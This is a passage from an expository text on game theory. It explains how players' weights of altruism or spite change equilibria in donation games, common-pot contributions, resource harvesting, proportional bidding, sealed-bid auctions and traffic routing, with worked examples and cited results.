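In some games the two thresholds coincide. In the donation game, each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is larger than c. Then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, and the thresholds are

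(T − R)/(R − S) = c/b and (P − S)/(T − P) = c/b.

The cost and benefit of giving don't depend on what the other player does, so neither does the best reply, and there is no middle range of α. The herders' problem is a donation game with c = 1 and b = 11. Biologists call the same inequality Hamilton's rule, with the relatedness of two animals in place of α.

### Contributing to a common pot

Now let n players contribute to a pot, which an organiser multiplies by m and divides equally among them, whoever contributed. The multiplier m lies between 1 and n. Each unit in the pot returns m/n to every player, so a unit costs its contributor 1 − m/n and gives the other players (n − 1)m/n in total. Contributing is a best reply if

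α ≥ (1 − m/n)/((n − 1)m/n) = (n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

*Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment* (2009) describes an experiment of this kind by Fehr and Simon Gächter. Four people each received 20 monetary units and could put any number of them into a project that returned 1.6 units for every unit invested. Each unit contributed costs its owner 0.6 and gives the other three people 1.2 in total, so the threshold is 0.5. Someone with a higher weight should contribute all 20 units, and someone with a lower weight none. The threshold for the four farmers with the irrigation project is only 1/12, because a contribution costs a farmer $2 and brings the others $24.

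Whether a larger group needs more altruism depends on whether the multiplier or each player's return per unit contributed stays fixed. If the multiplier stays at 1.6, the threshold rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.58 with ten, and approaches 0.625 in very large groups, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of their own contribution. If each player's return per unit stays at 0.4, the threshold falls to 1/6 with ten players, because each contribution helps nine others instead of three.

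### The selfishness level of a game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod recommended promoting cooperation by teaching people to care about each other's welfare. Apt and Schäfer (2014), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, cite this advice and ask how much care a given game requires. Their answer, the selfishness level, is the smallest weight at which some optimum is an equilibrium in pure strategies. Despite its name, it describes the game, not how selfish the players are.

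For each change by which a single player at an optimum could raise its own payoff, the α needed to prevent the change is the player's gain divided by the loss to everyone else. The largest of these ratios is the α needed to keep all the players at that optimum. If the game has several optima, the level is the smallest α that any of them needs.

Apt and Schäfer put their weight β on welfare, so they divide the gain by the loss of welfare instead, and call this ratio the "appeal factor" of the change. In the dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects from mutual cooperation gains 2 and the other loses 3, so welfare falls by 1 and the level is 2/1 = 2. Converting it with α = β/(1 + β) gives 2/3, the threshold against a cooperator.

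The table gives their results for several games. An infinite level corresponds to α = 1.

| Game | Selfishness level (β) | Smallest weight (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game in which each of n players can pay c to give b to every other player | c/(b(n − 1) − c) | c/(b(n − 1)) |
| Common pot with multiplier m | (1 − m/n)/(m − 1) | (n − m)/(m(n − 1)) |
| Traveller's dilemma with bonus k | (k − 1)/2 | (k − 1)/(k + 1) |
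| Splitting the cost of facilities, one facility per player | At most ½ × (highest cost/lowest cost) − 1, or 0 if this is negative | At most 1 − 2 × (lowest cost/highest cost), or 0 if this is negative |
| Matching pennies | Infinite | 1 |
| Tragedy of the commons | Infinite | 1 |
| Cournot and Bertrand competition | Infinite | 1 |

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers are equal, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus a bonus of k for the player who named it and minus a penalty of k for the other. Selfish players undercut each other down to 2, although their total payoff is highest when both name 100. If one player switches from 100 to 99, that player gains k − 1 and the other loses k + 1. A weight of 1/3 is therefore enough to keep both players at 100 when the bonus is 2, but they need a weight of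 about 0.96 when it is 50.

In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. One player wins a penny from the other if the sides match and loses a penny if they differ. Every outcome has a welfare of 0, so every outcome is an optimum. The loser can always gain by switching sides, but gains exactly what the winner loses, so only a weight of 1 removes the incentive to switch. If players can use mixed strategies, Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level drops to 0, because tossing the coin is already an equilibrium and an optimum.

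The commons has an infinite level for another reason. Here, each player takes a fraction of a resource, and each unit taken is worth 1 minus the total that everyone takes. The optimal total is one half. Suppose two players each take a quarter, and one of them takes an extra 0.01. That player gains 0.0024 and the other loses 0.0025, so the ratio of gain to loss is 0.96. For an extra 0.001, the ratio is 0.996. The ratio approaches 1 as the extra amount shrinks, so for any weight below 1, some small increase is still worth taking.

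Apt and Schäfer correctly conclude that no amount of welfare sharing can make these players select an optimum, but this understates how useful altruism is. With a weight of 0.9, the two players together take about 51% of the resource in equilibrium, close to the optimal 50%. They reach more than 99.9% of the best possible welfare, compared with 89% for selfish players.

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In Bertrand competition, two firms set prices and the cheaper one gets all the customers. A firm that charges slightly less than its rival almost doubles its profit and barely changes the firms' combined profit, so again only a weight of 1 makes cooperation an equilibrium. Customers are not players in either game, so their losses do not count towards welfare. The "optimum" is what a cartel would choose, and altruism between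 the firms would raise prices for customers.

A game can have a high price of stability and a low selfishness level, or the reverse. In the earlier example of three players and a shared line that cost 61, the price of stability was about 1.8. The only player tempted to leave would save a third of a unit and cost the other two a little over 20, so a weight of 1/61 keeps all three on the line. In a prisoners' dilemma with payoffs 1.9, 1, 0.99 and 0, selfish play lowers the players' welfare by only 1%, but cooperation is an equilibrium only if their weight is at least 0.9.

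Another difference is that adding a constant to every payoff leaves the selfishness level unchanged. Paying each herder a fixed subsidy changed their price of anarchy, but they need a weight of 1/11 with or without it.

### When everyone counts the same

If all players have a weight of 1, every optimum is an equilibrium. The proof takes three steps:

1. A player with α = 1 maximises its own payoff plus all the others' payoffs, which is welfare.
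2. At an optimum, welfare is as high as it can be, so no change of choice by any player can raise it.
3. No player can therefore gain, by its own weighted payoff, from changing its choice alone, so the optimum is an equilibrium.

The proof holds for any number of players and any payoffs, even when the optimum treats the players very unequally. In the experiment with T = 7 and S = 1, for example, the optimum when R = 3 is for one player to cooperate and the other to defect, since 7 + 1 is more than 3 + 3. If both players were fully altruistic, neither would have a reason to switch.

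Apt and Schäfer also prove that an optimum that is an equilibrium at one weight remains an equilibrium at any higher weight up to 1. As α rises towards 1, a player cares less about its own payoff and more about welfare, and no player can increase welfare by deviating from an optimum.

The proof doesn't rule out other, worse equilibria, because players may have to switch together to leave a bad outcome. Almeida (1999), in *Too Much (And Not Enough) of a Good Thing*, gives the example of a prisoners' dilemma with payoffs 5, 4, 3 and 0. Welfare is 8 if both players cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if only one cooperates. If two fully altruistic players are both defecting, they will keep defecting, because either would lower welfare by switching alone. The threshold for cooperating with a defector is (3 − 0)/(5 − 3) = 1.5, so players are sure to cooperate only if each values the other's payoff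 at least one and a half times as much as their own.

Some bad equilibria remain at any weight. In a small game from Apt and Schäfer, two players get 1 each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither can change anyone's payoff by switching alone, so no weight gives either a reason to switch. This is why the selfishness level requires only that some optimum is an equilibrium. If every equilibrium had to be an optimum, the level would be infinite even for this game.

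Equal weights can also create a coordination problem that selfish players don't have. *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists* (Tilley 1999) describes a game with two options, C and D. If both players choose the same option, they get $9 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose C gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Selfish players both choose C, which is better for them whatever the other does. Fully altruistic players care only that their choices match, since the total is $18 if they do and $10 if they don't. Both choosing C and both choosing D are equally good equilibria, and the players can't tell from the payoffs which one to expect.

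### Weights above 1

A player with a weight above 1 no longer maximises welfare, because it would give up a unit of its own payoff even if the other player gained slightly less than a unit. Two such players can create a dilemma that selfish players do not have. Suppose the material payoffs are these:

| | Second player: A | Second player: B |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: A** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **First player: B** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

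Selfish players both choose A and reach the optimum, because A earns 3 instead of 0 against A and 5 instead of 1 against B. Choosing B against A lowers a player's payoff by 3 and raises the other's by 2, so only a player with a weight above 3/2 prefers it. Against B, it lowers the player's payoff by 4 and raises the other's by 1, so the weight has to be above 4.

If both weights are between 3/2 and 4, one player chooses A and the other B in each equilibrium. If both are above 4, each player chooses B whatever the other does, and they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both chose A. Their weighted payoffs are lower too. With a weight of 5, each has a weighted payoff of 6 instead of 18.

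The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn called games with this structure altruist's dilemmas. In *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* (1996), they arise when people contribute to something that is worth less to the group than it costs. Heckathorn's example is his extended family, where the older relatives decided that the adults were spending too much on presents for one another. In the terms of the donation game, a present that costs $30 and is worth $20 to its recipient has a threshold of 30/20, or 1.5. Two people who each put a weight above 1.5 on the other's payoff will exchange such presents, and each will be $10 worse off. To spend less, the family put the names in a hat, so that each adult bought only one present.

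The weights must exceed 1 by an amount that depends on the game. In one of Tilley's examples, both players get $20 if they choose C and $19 if they choose D. If they choose differently, the one who chose C gets $40 and the other gets nothing. Selfish players both choose C. Tilley then gives each player a weight of 0.45 on their own payoff and 0.55 on the other's, which makes α about 1.22. D is then better whatever the other player chooses, so both choose D and get $19 each.

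In a similar game from Almeida, selfish players earn 3.5 each, while players with a weight of 4 end up with 3 each. The worse outcome becomes an equilibrium once the weight exceeds 2/3, although the better one remains an equilibrium too.

Tilley argues that exactly equal weights prevent prisoners' dilemmas, because a dilemma requires two players to rank the outcomes differently, and players who both maximise the total rank them the same way. He calls this remedy tenuous, since a small change in the weights can bring a dilemma back. Most people care about others to some extent, but few weigh everyone's interests exactly equally, so he expects many prisoners' dilemmas in real life.

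## Sharing one resource: harvesting and bidding

A herder choosing between a small and a large herd changes that choice only when α passes a threshold, whereas a user who can take any amount of a resource adjusts to every change in α, so even a little altruism helps. Bidders also adjust gradually, but their savings may come at the seller's expense.

### Harvesting

In Apt and Schäfer's commons game, n users share a resource such as a fishing ground. User i takes x_i, and each unit taken is worth 1 − X, where X is the total taken. User i therefore earns x_i(1 − X), and welfare is X(1 − X), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when X = 1/2.

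A small extra catch earns a user 1 − X per unit, but it also lowers the value of all the fish already caught. Per extra unit, the user loses x_i on their own catch, and the others lose X − x_i on theirs. A user with weight α keeps fishing until

1 − X = x_i + α(X − x_i).

If all users have the same weight, each takes X/n. Substituting this for x_i and solving for X gives

X = n/(n + 1 + α(n − 1)).

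Selfish users together take n/(n + 1) of the resource, which is nearly all of it in a large group. As α rises to 1, the total falls to the optimum of 1/2. The table shows welfare as a share of the best possible.

| Number of users | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| 10 | 33% | 54% | 92% | 100% |
| 100 | 4% | 35% | 89% | 100% |

Altruism matters most in large groups, where selfish users waste almost everything. Spite also does more damage as the group grows. The users take a total of 1, and so earn nothing, when α = −1/(n − 1), which is −1 for two users and −1/9 for ten.

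### Two users with different weights

Now let user 1 have weight a and user 2 weight b. The stopping condition for user 1 becomes 1 − 2x_1 − (1 + a)x_2 = 0, so the two best replies are

x_1 = (1 − (1 + a)x_2)/2 and x_2 = (1 − (1 + b)x_1)/2.

Substituting the second into the first gives

x_1 = (1 − a)/D, where D = 4 − (1 + a)(1 + b),

and in the same way x_2 = (1 − b)/D. The value left in each unit, 1 − X, works out as (1 − ab)/D. The payoffs are therefore

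π_1 = (1 − a)(1 − ab)/D² and π_2 = (1 − b)(1 − ab)/D².

The catches and the payoffs are both in the ratio 1 − a to 1 − b. The table pairs a selfish user 1 with different kinds of user 2.

| Weight of user 2 | User 1 takes | User 2 takes | User 1 earns | User 2 earns | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.204 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
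| 1/2 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

A selfish user facing a full altruist takes 1/2 and earns 1/4, while the altruist takes nothing and earns nothing. Total use is optimal, but the division is as unequal as possible.

To see how they get there, suppose both start by taking 1/4. The selfish user's best reply is 3/8. The altruist wants the total to be 1/2 and doesn't mind who takes it, so the altruist cuts back to 1/8. The selfish user then takes 7/16 and the altruist 1/16, and their shares continue towards 1/2 and 0. At no stage does the altruist have a reason to take more, because that would push the total above 1/2 and reduce welfare.

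If both users are full altruists, D is 0 and the formula gives no answer. Each user's best reply is then to bring the total to 1/2, so every division of that amount is an equilibrium. The users need some other rule to decide how to share it.

Spite, by contrast, can raise a user's own payoff. A user with a weight of −1/2 gets 0.122 against a selfish user, whereas a selfish user in the same position would get 0.111. The spiteful user takes more, and the selfish user's best reply is to take less. This advantage matters when weights spread through a population according to the payoffs of the users who hold them.

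### Dividing a resource in proportion to bids

A network operator with limited capacity might want to give more of it to users who value it more, without asking them what every possible amount is worth to them. The mathematician Frank Kelly proposed a simple method in 1997. Each user i submits a single bid x_i, pays it, and receives the fraction x_i/X of the capacity, where X is now the sum of the bids.

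Suppose first that the whole capacity is worth V to every user, and a fraction of it is worth that fraction of V. User i's payoff is then V × x_i/X − x_i. If user i raises their bid slightly, their share grows at the rate (X − x_i)/X², and the others' combined share shrinks at the same rate. A user with weight α subtracts α times the others' loss from their own gain, so they raise their bid until

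(1 − α) × V × (X − x_i)/X² = 1.

When all users have the same weight, X = n × x_i, and each bids

x_i = (1 − α)V(n − 1)/n².

With V = 2 and two users, each user's equilibrium bid is (1 − α)/2. Because the bids are equal, each user receives half the capacity, worth 1. Selfish users (α = 0) bid 0.5 each and are left with 0.5. Users with α = 1/2 bid 0.25 and are left with 0.75, while users with α = −1 bid 1 and are left with nothing. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave the two-user case with V = 2 to language models in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*.

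Bids approach 0 as α approaches 1, but there is no equilibrium at α = 1. As long as somebody bids a positive amount, full altruists prefer a smaller total payment, but if everyone bids 0, nobody gets the capacity. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, point out the same problem for a single user, who can get all the capacity with any positive bid and so always prefers a smaller one.

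If the two users have different weights, their bids are in the ratio 1 − a to 1 − b, like the catches of the two fishers. A selfish user facing a user with α = 1/2 bids 0.44, while the other bids 0.22, so the selfish user gets two thirds of the capacity. The selfish user's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.89, and the altruist's payoff is 0.44.

If an operator receives the bids, lower bids only move money from the operator to the users, and their combined payoffs always add up to V. Altruism among the users then works like an agreement between buyers to keep the price down. The same formula also describes a Tullock contest, in which rivals spend money or effort on a prize and each one's chance of winning is their share of the total spending. If that spending achieves nothing else, as with some lobbying, reducing it benefits society. Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock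 Contest*, proved that two contestants can only gain from mutual altruism and only lose from mutual spite.

### When users value the resource differently

In the case above, every division of the capacity has the same total value, so selfish bidding can't lower that total. When users value the capacity differently, selfish bidding can give too much of it to users who value it less. Johari and Tsitsiklis compare the total value users get from their shares in equilibrium with the highest possible total. They leave out the bids, which only move money from users to the operator.

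Suppose the whole capacity is worth v_i to user i, who receives a share d_i. A selfish user raises their bid until

v_i × (1 − d_i) = X.

The sum of the bids, X, is also the price of the whole capacity. If users ignored their own effect on the price, they would keep raising their bids until X reached the highest v_i, and only the user with that value would want any capacity at that price. A user with a large share knows that a higher bid makes the whole share more expensive, and so holds back. The factor 1 − d_i measures how much each user holds back.

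In the worst case, the capacity is worth 1 to one user and about 1/2 to each of a very large number of others. The optimum gives it all to the first user, for a total value of 1. In equilibrium, the small users, whose shares are close to 0, bid until the price equals their value of 1/2. The first user stops at a share of 1/2, where 1 × (1 − 1/2) equals the price. The total value is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

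Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that selfish bidders always keep at least 3/4 of the best total. The main steps are these:

1. Values that level off as a user's share grows can't produce a worse ratio than values that rise in a straight line. Replacing each curve with a line that has the same slope at the equilibrium leaves the equilibrium unchanged and can only lower the ratio.
2. Let the highest value be 1 and let its owner receive a share d, so the price is 1 − d. Every other user with a share must have a value of at least 1 − d, since v_i × (1 − d_i) also equals the price.
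3. The others receive 1 − d in total, so the total value is at least d + (1 − d)².
4. This expression is lowest at d = 1/2, where it equals 3/4.

Altruism reduces this loss too. With a weight of α, a user also subtracts α times the value that the others get from their shares, so the condition becomes

v_i × (1 − d_i) − α × (the others' total value) = X.

In the worst case, the left side is (1 − d)(1 − α/2) for the first user and 1/2 − α(1 + d)/2 for each small user. Setting these equal gives the first user's share, d = 1/(2(1 − α)). With a weight of 1/4, the first user receives two thirds of the capacity and the total rises to 5/6. This share approaches the whole capacity as the weight approaches 1/2. The small users bid less because most of any capacity they gained would come from the first user, who values it more.

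An operator can get a similar improvement from selfish users by changing the rules. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis, 2026) proposes a family of mechanisms with a parameter r between 0 and 1. Users receive shares in proportion to their bids raised to the power 1/r, and all pay the same price per unit. Setting r = 1 gives Kelly's method. Users have less incentive to hold back as r falls. A user with half the capacity acts as if additional capacity were worth 50% of its true value when r = 1, but 99% when r = 0.01.

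The equilibrium total is at least (1 + 2√r)/(1 + √r)² of the best total. This bound is 75% at r = 1, 89% at r = 1/4 and over 99% at r = 0.01. It fails in the limiting case r = 0, where the highest bidders split the capacity equally and the best total can be n/2 times the equilibrium total.

### One item and two bidders

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A selfish bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. Their bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay, so bidding more could change the outcome only by making them win at a price above the item's value.

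However, the loser's bid sets the winner's price, and a spiteful loser wants that price to be higher. Sharma and Sandholm (2010), in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, give an example in which the item is worth 5 to one bidder and 10 to the other, and each puts a weight of −0.1 on the other's payoff. If both bid their values, the winner gains 5 and the loser's weighted payoff is −0.5. If the loser bids 8 instead, the winner gains only 2 and the loser's weighted payoff rises to −0.2.

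In practice the loser doesn't know the winner's value and risks winning at too high a price. Suppose each bidder knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Each maximises (1 − s) times their own gain minus s times the rival's gain, so α = −s/(1 − s). Both use the same bidding rule b(v), a straight line with slope k. Now suppose a bidder with value v considers raising their bid by a tiny amount δ.

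With probability 1 − v, the rival has the higher value, still wins, and pays δ more. The bidder counts this as a gain of s(1 − v)δ. With probability δ/k, the rival's bid lies in the small gap between the old bid and the new one, and the bidder now wins. The rival's value is then practically equal to v. The bidder pays about b(v), which adds (1 − s)(v − b(v)) to their weighted payoff, and the rival misses out on the same gain, which adds s(v − b(v)). Together these come to v − b(v), a loss if the bid is above the value. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance:

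s(1 − v) = (b(v) − v)/k.

A bidder with a value of 1 knows that no rival has a higher value, so they have no reason to bid above it. The line must therefore pass through b(1) = 1, which makes it b(v) = 1 − k(1 − v). Putting this into the condition gives sk = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + s) and

b(v) = (v + s)/(1 + s).

With s = 1/3, or α = −1/2, a bidder who values the item at 0 bids 0.25, and one who values it at 0.4 bids 0.55. Bidders with low values overbid the most because they are the most likely to lose and so to set the price. Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, derived the same rule in different notation and showed that it doesn't depend on the number of bidders.

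Altruists have the opposite motive, because a lower bid reduces the price a winning rival pays. Making s negative in the formula does not give their equilibrium bids. For α = 1/3, s would be −1/2 and the formula would become 2v − 1, which is negative for any value below one half. The solution must instead start from a bidder with a value of 0, who bids 0 because a higher bid could only raise the price the rival pays. For α = 1/3, the equilibrium rule is then b(v) = v².

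To check this, suppose the rival follows the rule and the bidder bids z², winning whenever the rival's value is below z. The bidder's expected gain is vz − z³/3, and the rival's is 1/2 − 3z²/2 + z³. The bidder's gain plus a third of the rival's is vz − z²/2 + 1/6, which is highest at z = v, so the bidder's best reply is v². For any other positive weight α below 1, except 1/2, the rule is b(v) = (v − c + c(1 − v)^(1/c))/(1 − c), where c = α/(1 − α).

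### What spite and altruism do to the seller

When both bidders have the same weight, the one with the higher value still wins. The weight changes only the price, and so how the winner and the seller split the gains.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. Two selfish bidders each bid half their value, while two bidders with altruism weight α each bid (1 − α)/(2 − α) times their value. The table compares the seller's expected price in the two kinds of auction.

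| Bidders' weight | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| α = 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| α = −1/2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| α = −1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Only the rival's loss counts (s = 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Selfish bidders pay the same on average in first-price and second-price auctions. Morgan and colleagues proved that equally spiteful bidders pay more in the second-price auction, for any number of bidders and any smooth distribution of values, as long as they don't weigh a rival's gain more heavily than their own. In a first-price auction, a spiteful bidder can hurt a rival only by beating them, while in a second-price auction the bidder can also raise the price a winning rival pays. The calculation for α = 1/3 shows the reverse for altruists: the seller loses more in the second-price auction, where the loser can lower the winner's price by bidding less.

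Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2005), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, found the same ranking for even slightly spiteful bidders. The two auctions raise equal revenue only if all bidders are selfish or all care about nothing but their rivals' losses. In a later version, Brandt and colleagues added that when bidders know each other's values, the seller earns less from a second-price auction, and more from a first-price one, than when they don't.

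The ranking may not hold if bidders differ in how spiteful they are. Sharma and Sandholm calculated that with weights of −0.9 and −0.1, the first-price auction raises 0.63 and the second-price auction 0.49. These figures are doubtful because the calculation has the more spiteful bidder offering up to 0.90 in the first-price auction, when 0.51 would be certain to beat a rival who never bids above about 0.50. They also conclude, more safely, that bidders with different weights bid differently even when they value the item equally, so the item sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less.

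### Evidence of spiteful bidding

People in laboratory auctions often bid more than selfish theory predicts. Morgan and colleagues cite an experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman in which two bidders in a first-price auction bid about two thirds of their value instead of half. These bids fit a weight of −1, but they fit equally well with selfish bidders who dislike risk and bid higher to make winning more likely. Morgan and colleagues prove that bids in first-price auctions alone can never distinguish the two explanations. Second-price auctions make it possible to tell them apart, because a selfish bidder should bid their exact value there however much they dislike risk. In an experiment reported in *Spite vs. risk*, spite explained bids better than risk aversion did in a second-price auction where losers also pay.

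Companies may bid spitefully for commercial reasons, since a rival that overpays in an auction has less money to compete with afterwards. Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, describe Israel's 2020 auction of 5G mobile frequencies, in which Cellcom paid 30% more than Pelephone for an inferior bundle. Cellcom's chief executive said that its competitors had chosen to hurt it. The company challenged the auction in court and lost. In Switzerland in 2012, Sunrise paid 34% more than Swisscom, also for an inferior bundle. These prices are consistent with spite but don't prove it.

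Aradhye and colleagues also asked which auctions are immune to spite. They assumed the mildest possible kind, in which bidders hurt a rival only when it doesn't reduce their own payoff. Even this affects the second-price auction, because a loser can raise their bid to just below the winner's at no cost, making the winner pay more.

They proved that only one kind of sale is immune if bidders must have no reason to misreport their values and must never risk a loss by reporting them honestly. The seller must offer the item to the bidders one at a time, in a fixed order and at prices set in advance, and sell it to the first who accepts. Nobody's bid can then affect anyone else's price, but the item may go to an early bidder who values it at 0.6 even if a later one values it at 0.9. If the seller must also treat all bidders alike, or may sell only to the highest bidder, the only immune auction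 never sells the item.

### The weight as a private tax

In all these games, a player with weight α behaves like a selfish player who pays a tax equal to α times the harm they do to others. A fisher's extra unit reduces the others' payoffs by a total of X − x_i, so the fisher acts as if each unit carried a tax of α(X − x_i). In the Kelly mechanism, the tax falls on higher bids, which shrink the others' shares. For a spiteful bidder, the tax is negative, so it acts as a subsidy for raising a rival's price.

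A real tax, such as a road toll, can therefore make selfish users behave like altruists. Two selfish fishers who pay 1/4 per unit each take 1/4, the same as two full altruists who divide the catch equally. Each earns 1/8 from fishing and pays 1/16 in tax. If the government keeps the money, each is left with 1/16, less than the 1/9 they would earn with no tax. The tax makes them better off only if the government refunds it, whereas the altruists earn 1/8 each without a tax or refund.

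Another approach is to pay players a share of one another's payoffs. *Achieving an Efficient and Fair Equilibrium Through Taxation* (2017) calls such schemes altruism mechanisms and notes that they often need an outside budget. Turning the two fishers into full altruists would require paying each of them 1/8, for a total equal to the value of the entire catch.

An altruist treats the harm to others as a private tax on their own catch. Unlike a tax that a government can impose on everyone, it doesn't apply to selfish fishers. When a selfish fisher takes 1/2, each unit that a fully altruistic neighbour catches is worth 1/2 but reduces the selfish fisher's payoff by 1/2. The private tax equals the full value of the fish, so the altruist catches none.

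## Choosing among many resources when all players have the same weight

When fishers with equal weights share one fishing ground, every increase in altruism brings their catch closer to the optimum. Altruism can also help players who choose among several roads, servers or facilities, but in some of these games, the worst equilibrium gets worse as altruism increases.

### Two roads and a very large number of drivers

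Suppose a very large number of drivers travel between the same two towns. The wide road always takes one hour. The short road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it.

As on any road with very many drivers, an altruist weighs the rate at which extra traffic delays others. On the short road this rate is x, so a driver with weight α treats the road as if it took x + αx hours. Drivers move to it until (1 + α)x = 1, so its share is

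x = 1/(1 + α).

The total travel time is x × x on the short road plus 1 − x on the wide one.

| Weight | Share on the short road | Time on the short road | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1 | 60 minutes | 1 |
| α = 0.5 | 2/3 | 40 minutes | 7/9 |
| α = 1 | 1/2 | 30 minutes | 3/4 |

Selfish drivers all crowd onto the short road until it is as slow as the wide one, which gives a price of anarchy of 4/3. If all drivers have an altruism weight of one half, they achieve eight ninths of the possible saving. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, suggest a psychological interpretation of this altruism. A driver who thinks "my car makes no difference" has no reason to take the wide road, unless they ask what would happen if everyone reasoned that way.

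Altruism also makes the journeys unequal. Selfish drivers all take an hour, while half of the full altruists take an hour and the other half 30 minutes. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) proposes that a planner assign routes to minimise a weighted sum, with weight α on total travel time and 1 − α on the quantity that selfish drivers in effect minimise. In experiments, intermediate values of α gave good compromises between speed and fairness.

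### The weight as a toll

The weight acts as a toll on the short road equivalent to αx hours, like the private tax on a fisher's catch. With α = 0.5, the short road takes 40 minutes and the toll is equivalent to another 20, so the total equals the hour that the wide road takes.

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging drivers for the delay they cause. His toll is a fixed amount, calculated from the traffic at the optimum, so here it would be worth 30 minutes. Selfish drivers then use the short road until x + 1/2 = 1, so half of them take it, which is the optimal share.

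The fixed toll and the weight have different effects when drivers mind the toll less than the planner expected. If drivers value their money half as highly as the planner assumed, a fixed toll meant to be worth 30 minutes is worth only 15 to them, and three quarters of them take the short road. If the toll instead rises and falls with the traffic, they behave like altruists with a weight of 0.5, and two thirds take the short road. Chen and colleagues' results on altruism therefore also apply to traffic-dependent tolls, with α as the rate at which drivers convert the toll into time.

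As with the tax on fishers, drivers benefit from the toll only if they get the money back. Without a refund, travel time and Pigou's toll together cost every driver on either road the equivalent of 60 minutes, the same as with no toll. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) cites a general result by Richard Cole, Yevgeniy Dodis and Tim Roughgarden. They showed that if tolls count as part of drivers' costs, charging drivers for the delay they cause brings no improvement on any network where travel times rise linearly with traffic.

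### Bounds for any road network

In *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* (2008), Po-An Chen and David Kempe showed that if there are very many drivers and each has a weight of at least α > 0, the price of anarchy is at most 1/α on every road network, wherever the drivers are going. The only other condition is that each equal addition to a road's traffic must increase the total delay on that road by at least as much as the one before.

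There is no such limit when drivers are selfish. Suppose the short road takes x¹⁰ hours, so it is quick until it is nearly full and then slows abruptly. Selfish drivers all still use it and take an hour, so their total travel time is 3.5 times the optimum. If drivers have a weight of 0.5, about a sixth of them take the wide road, and the total is only 7% above the optimum.

When travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, Chen and Kempe's bound is

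4/(3 + 2α − α²).

The bound is 4/3 for selfish drivers, 16/15 for α = 0.5 and 1 for full altruists. Some networks reach it exactly. For α = 0.5, this happens when the wide road takes 90 minutes instead of 60. If all the drivers use the short road, it takes 60 minutes, and each driver counts another 30 for the delay to others, so nobody prefers the wide road. At the optimum, a quarter of the drivers would take the wide road, and the total travel time would be 15/16 as long.

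The formula also holds for spiteful drivers, at least for weights above −1. For α = −0.5, it gives about 2.3. These drivers will stay on the short road for 60 minutes when the wide one takes 30, because each gets some satisfaction from slowing down the others.

### Potential functions

In most practical problems there are finitely many players, and each noticeably affects the others. The economist Robert Rosenthal defined congestion games for this case in 1973. In these games, the cost of each resource depends only on how many players use it. A player who chooses several resources, such as the streets along a route, has a total cost equal to the sum of their costs.

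Rosenthal proved that selfish players always have an equilibrium in pure strategies. His proof uses a potential function, which assigns a number to every combination of choices so that when one player switches, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost. A resource with k users contributes the sum of its costs with one user, with two users, and so on up to k, and the potential is the total of these contributions over all the resources.

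For example, suppose three drivers can each take a short road, which takes 10 minutes times the number of drivers on it, or a wide road, which always takes 25 minutes. With two drivers on the short road, the potential is 10 + 20 for the short road plus 25 for the wide one, or 55. If the third driver switches to the short road, the potential rises by 5 to 60, and that driver's own time also rises by 5 minutes, from 25 to 30.

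| Drivers on the short road | Potential | Total time | Mixture for α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 55 | 65 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 60 | 90 | 82.5 |

When the potential is at its lowest, no driver can save time by switching roads alone, because such a switch would lower the potential further. That combination of choices is therefore an equilibrium, and in this example it has two drivers on the short road. If selfish drivers switch to quicker roads one at a time, they must eventually stop, because each switch lowers the potential and the number of combinations is finite.

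If all players have the same weight α, the potential becomes

(1 − α) × Rosenthal's potential + α × total cost.

An altruist's weighted cost is (1 − α) times their own cost plus α times the total cost. When an altruist switches resources, their own cost changes by the same amount as Rosenthal's potential. Their weighted cost therefore changes by the same amount as a mixture of (1 − α) times the potential plus α times the total cost. As α rises from 0 to 1, this mixture moves from the potential, which selfish players in effect minimise, to the total cost. For α = 0.75, the lowest value in the table is 60, with one driver on the short road, which is the optimum.

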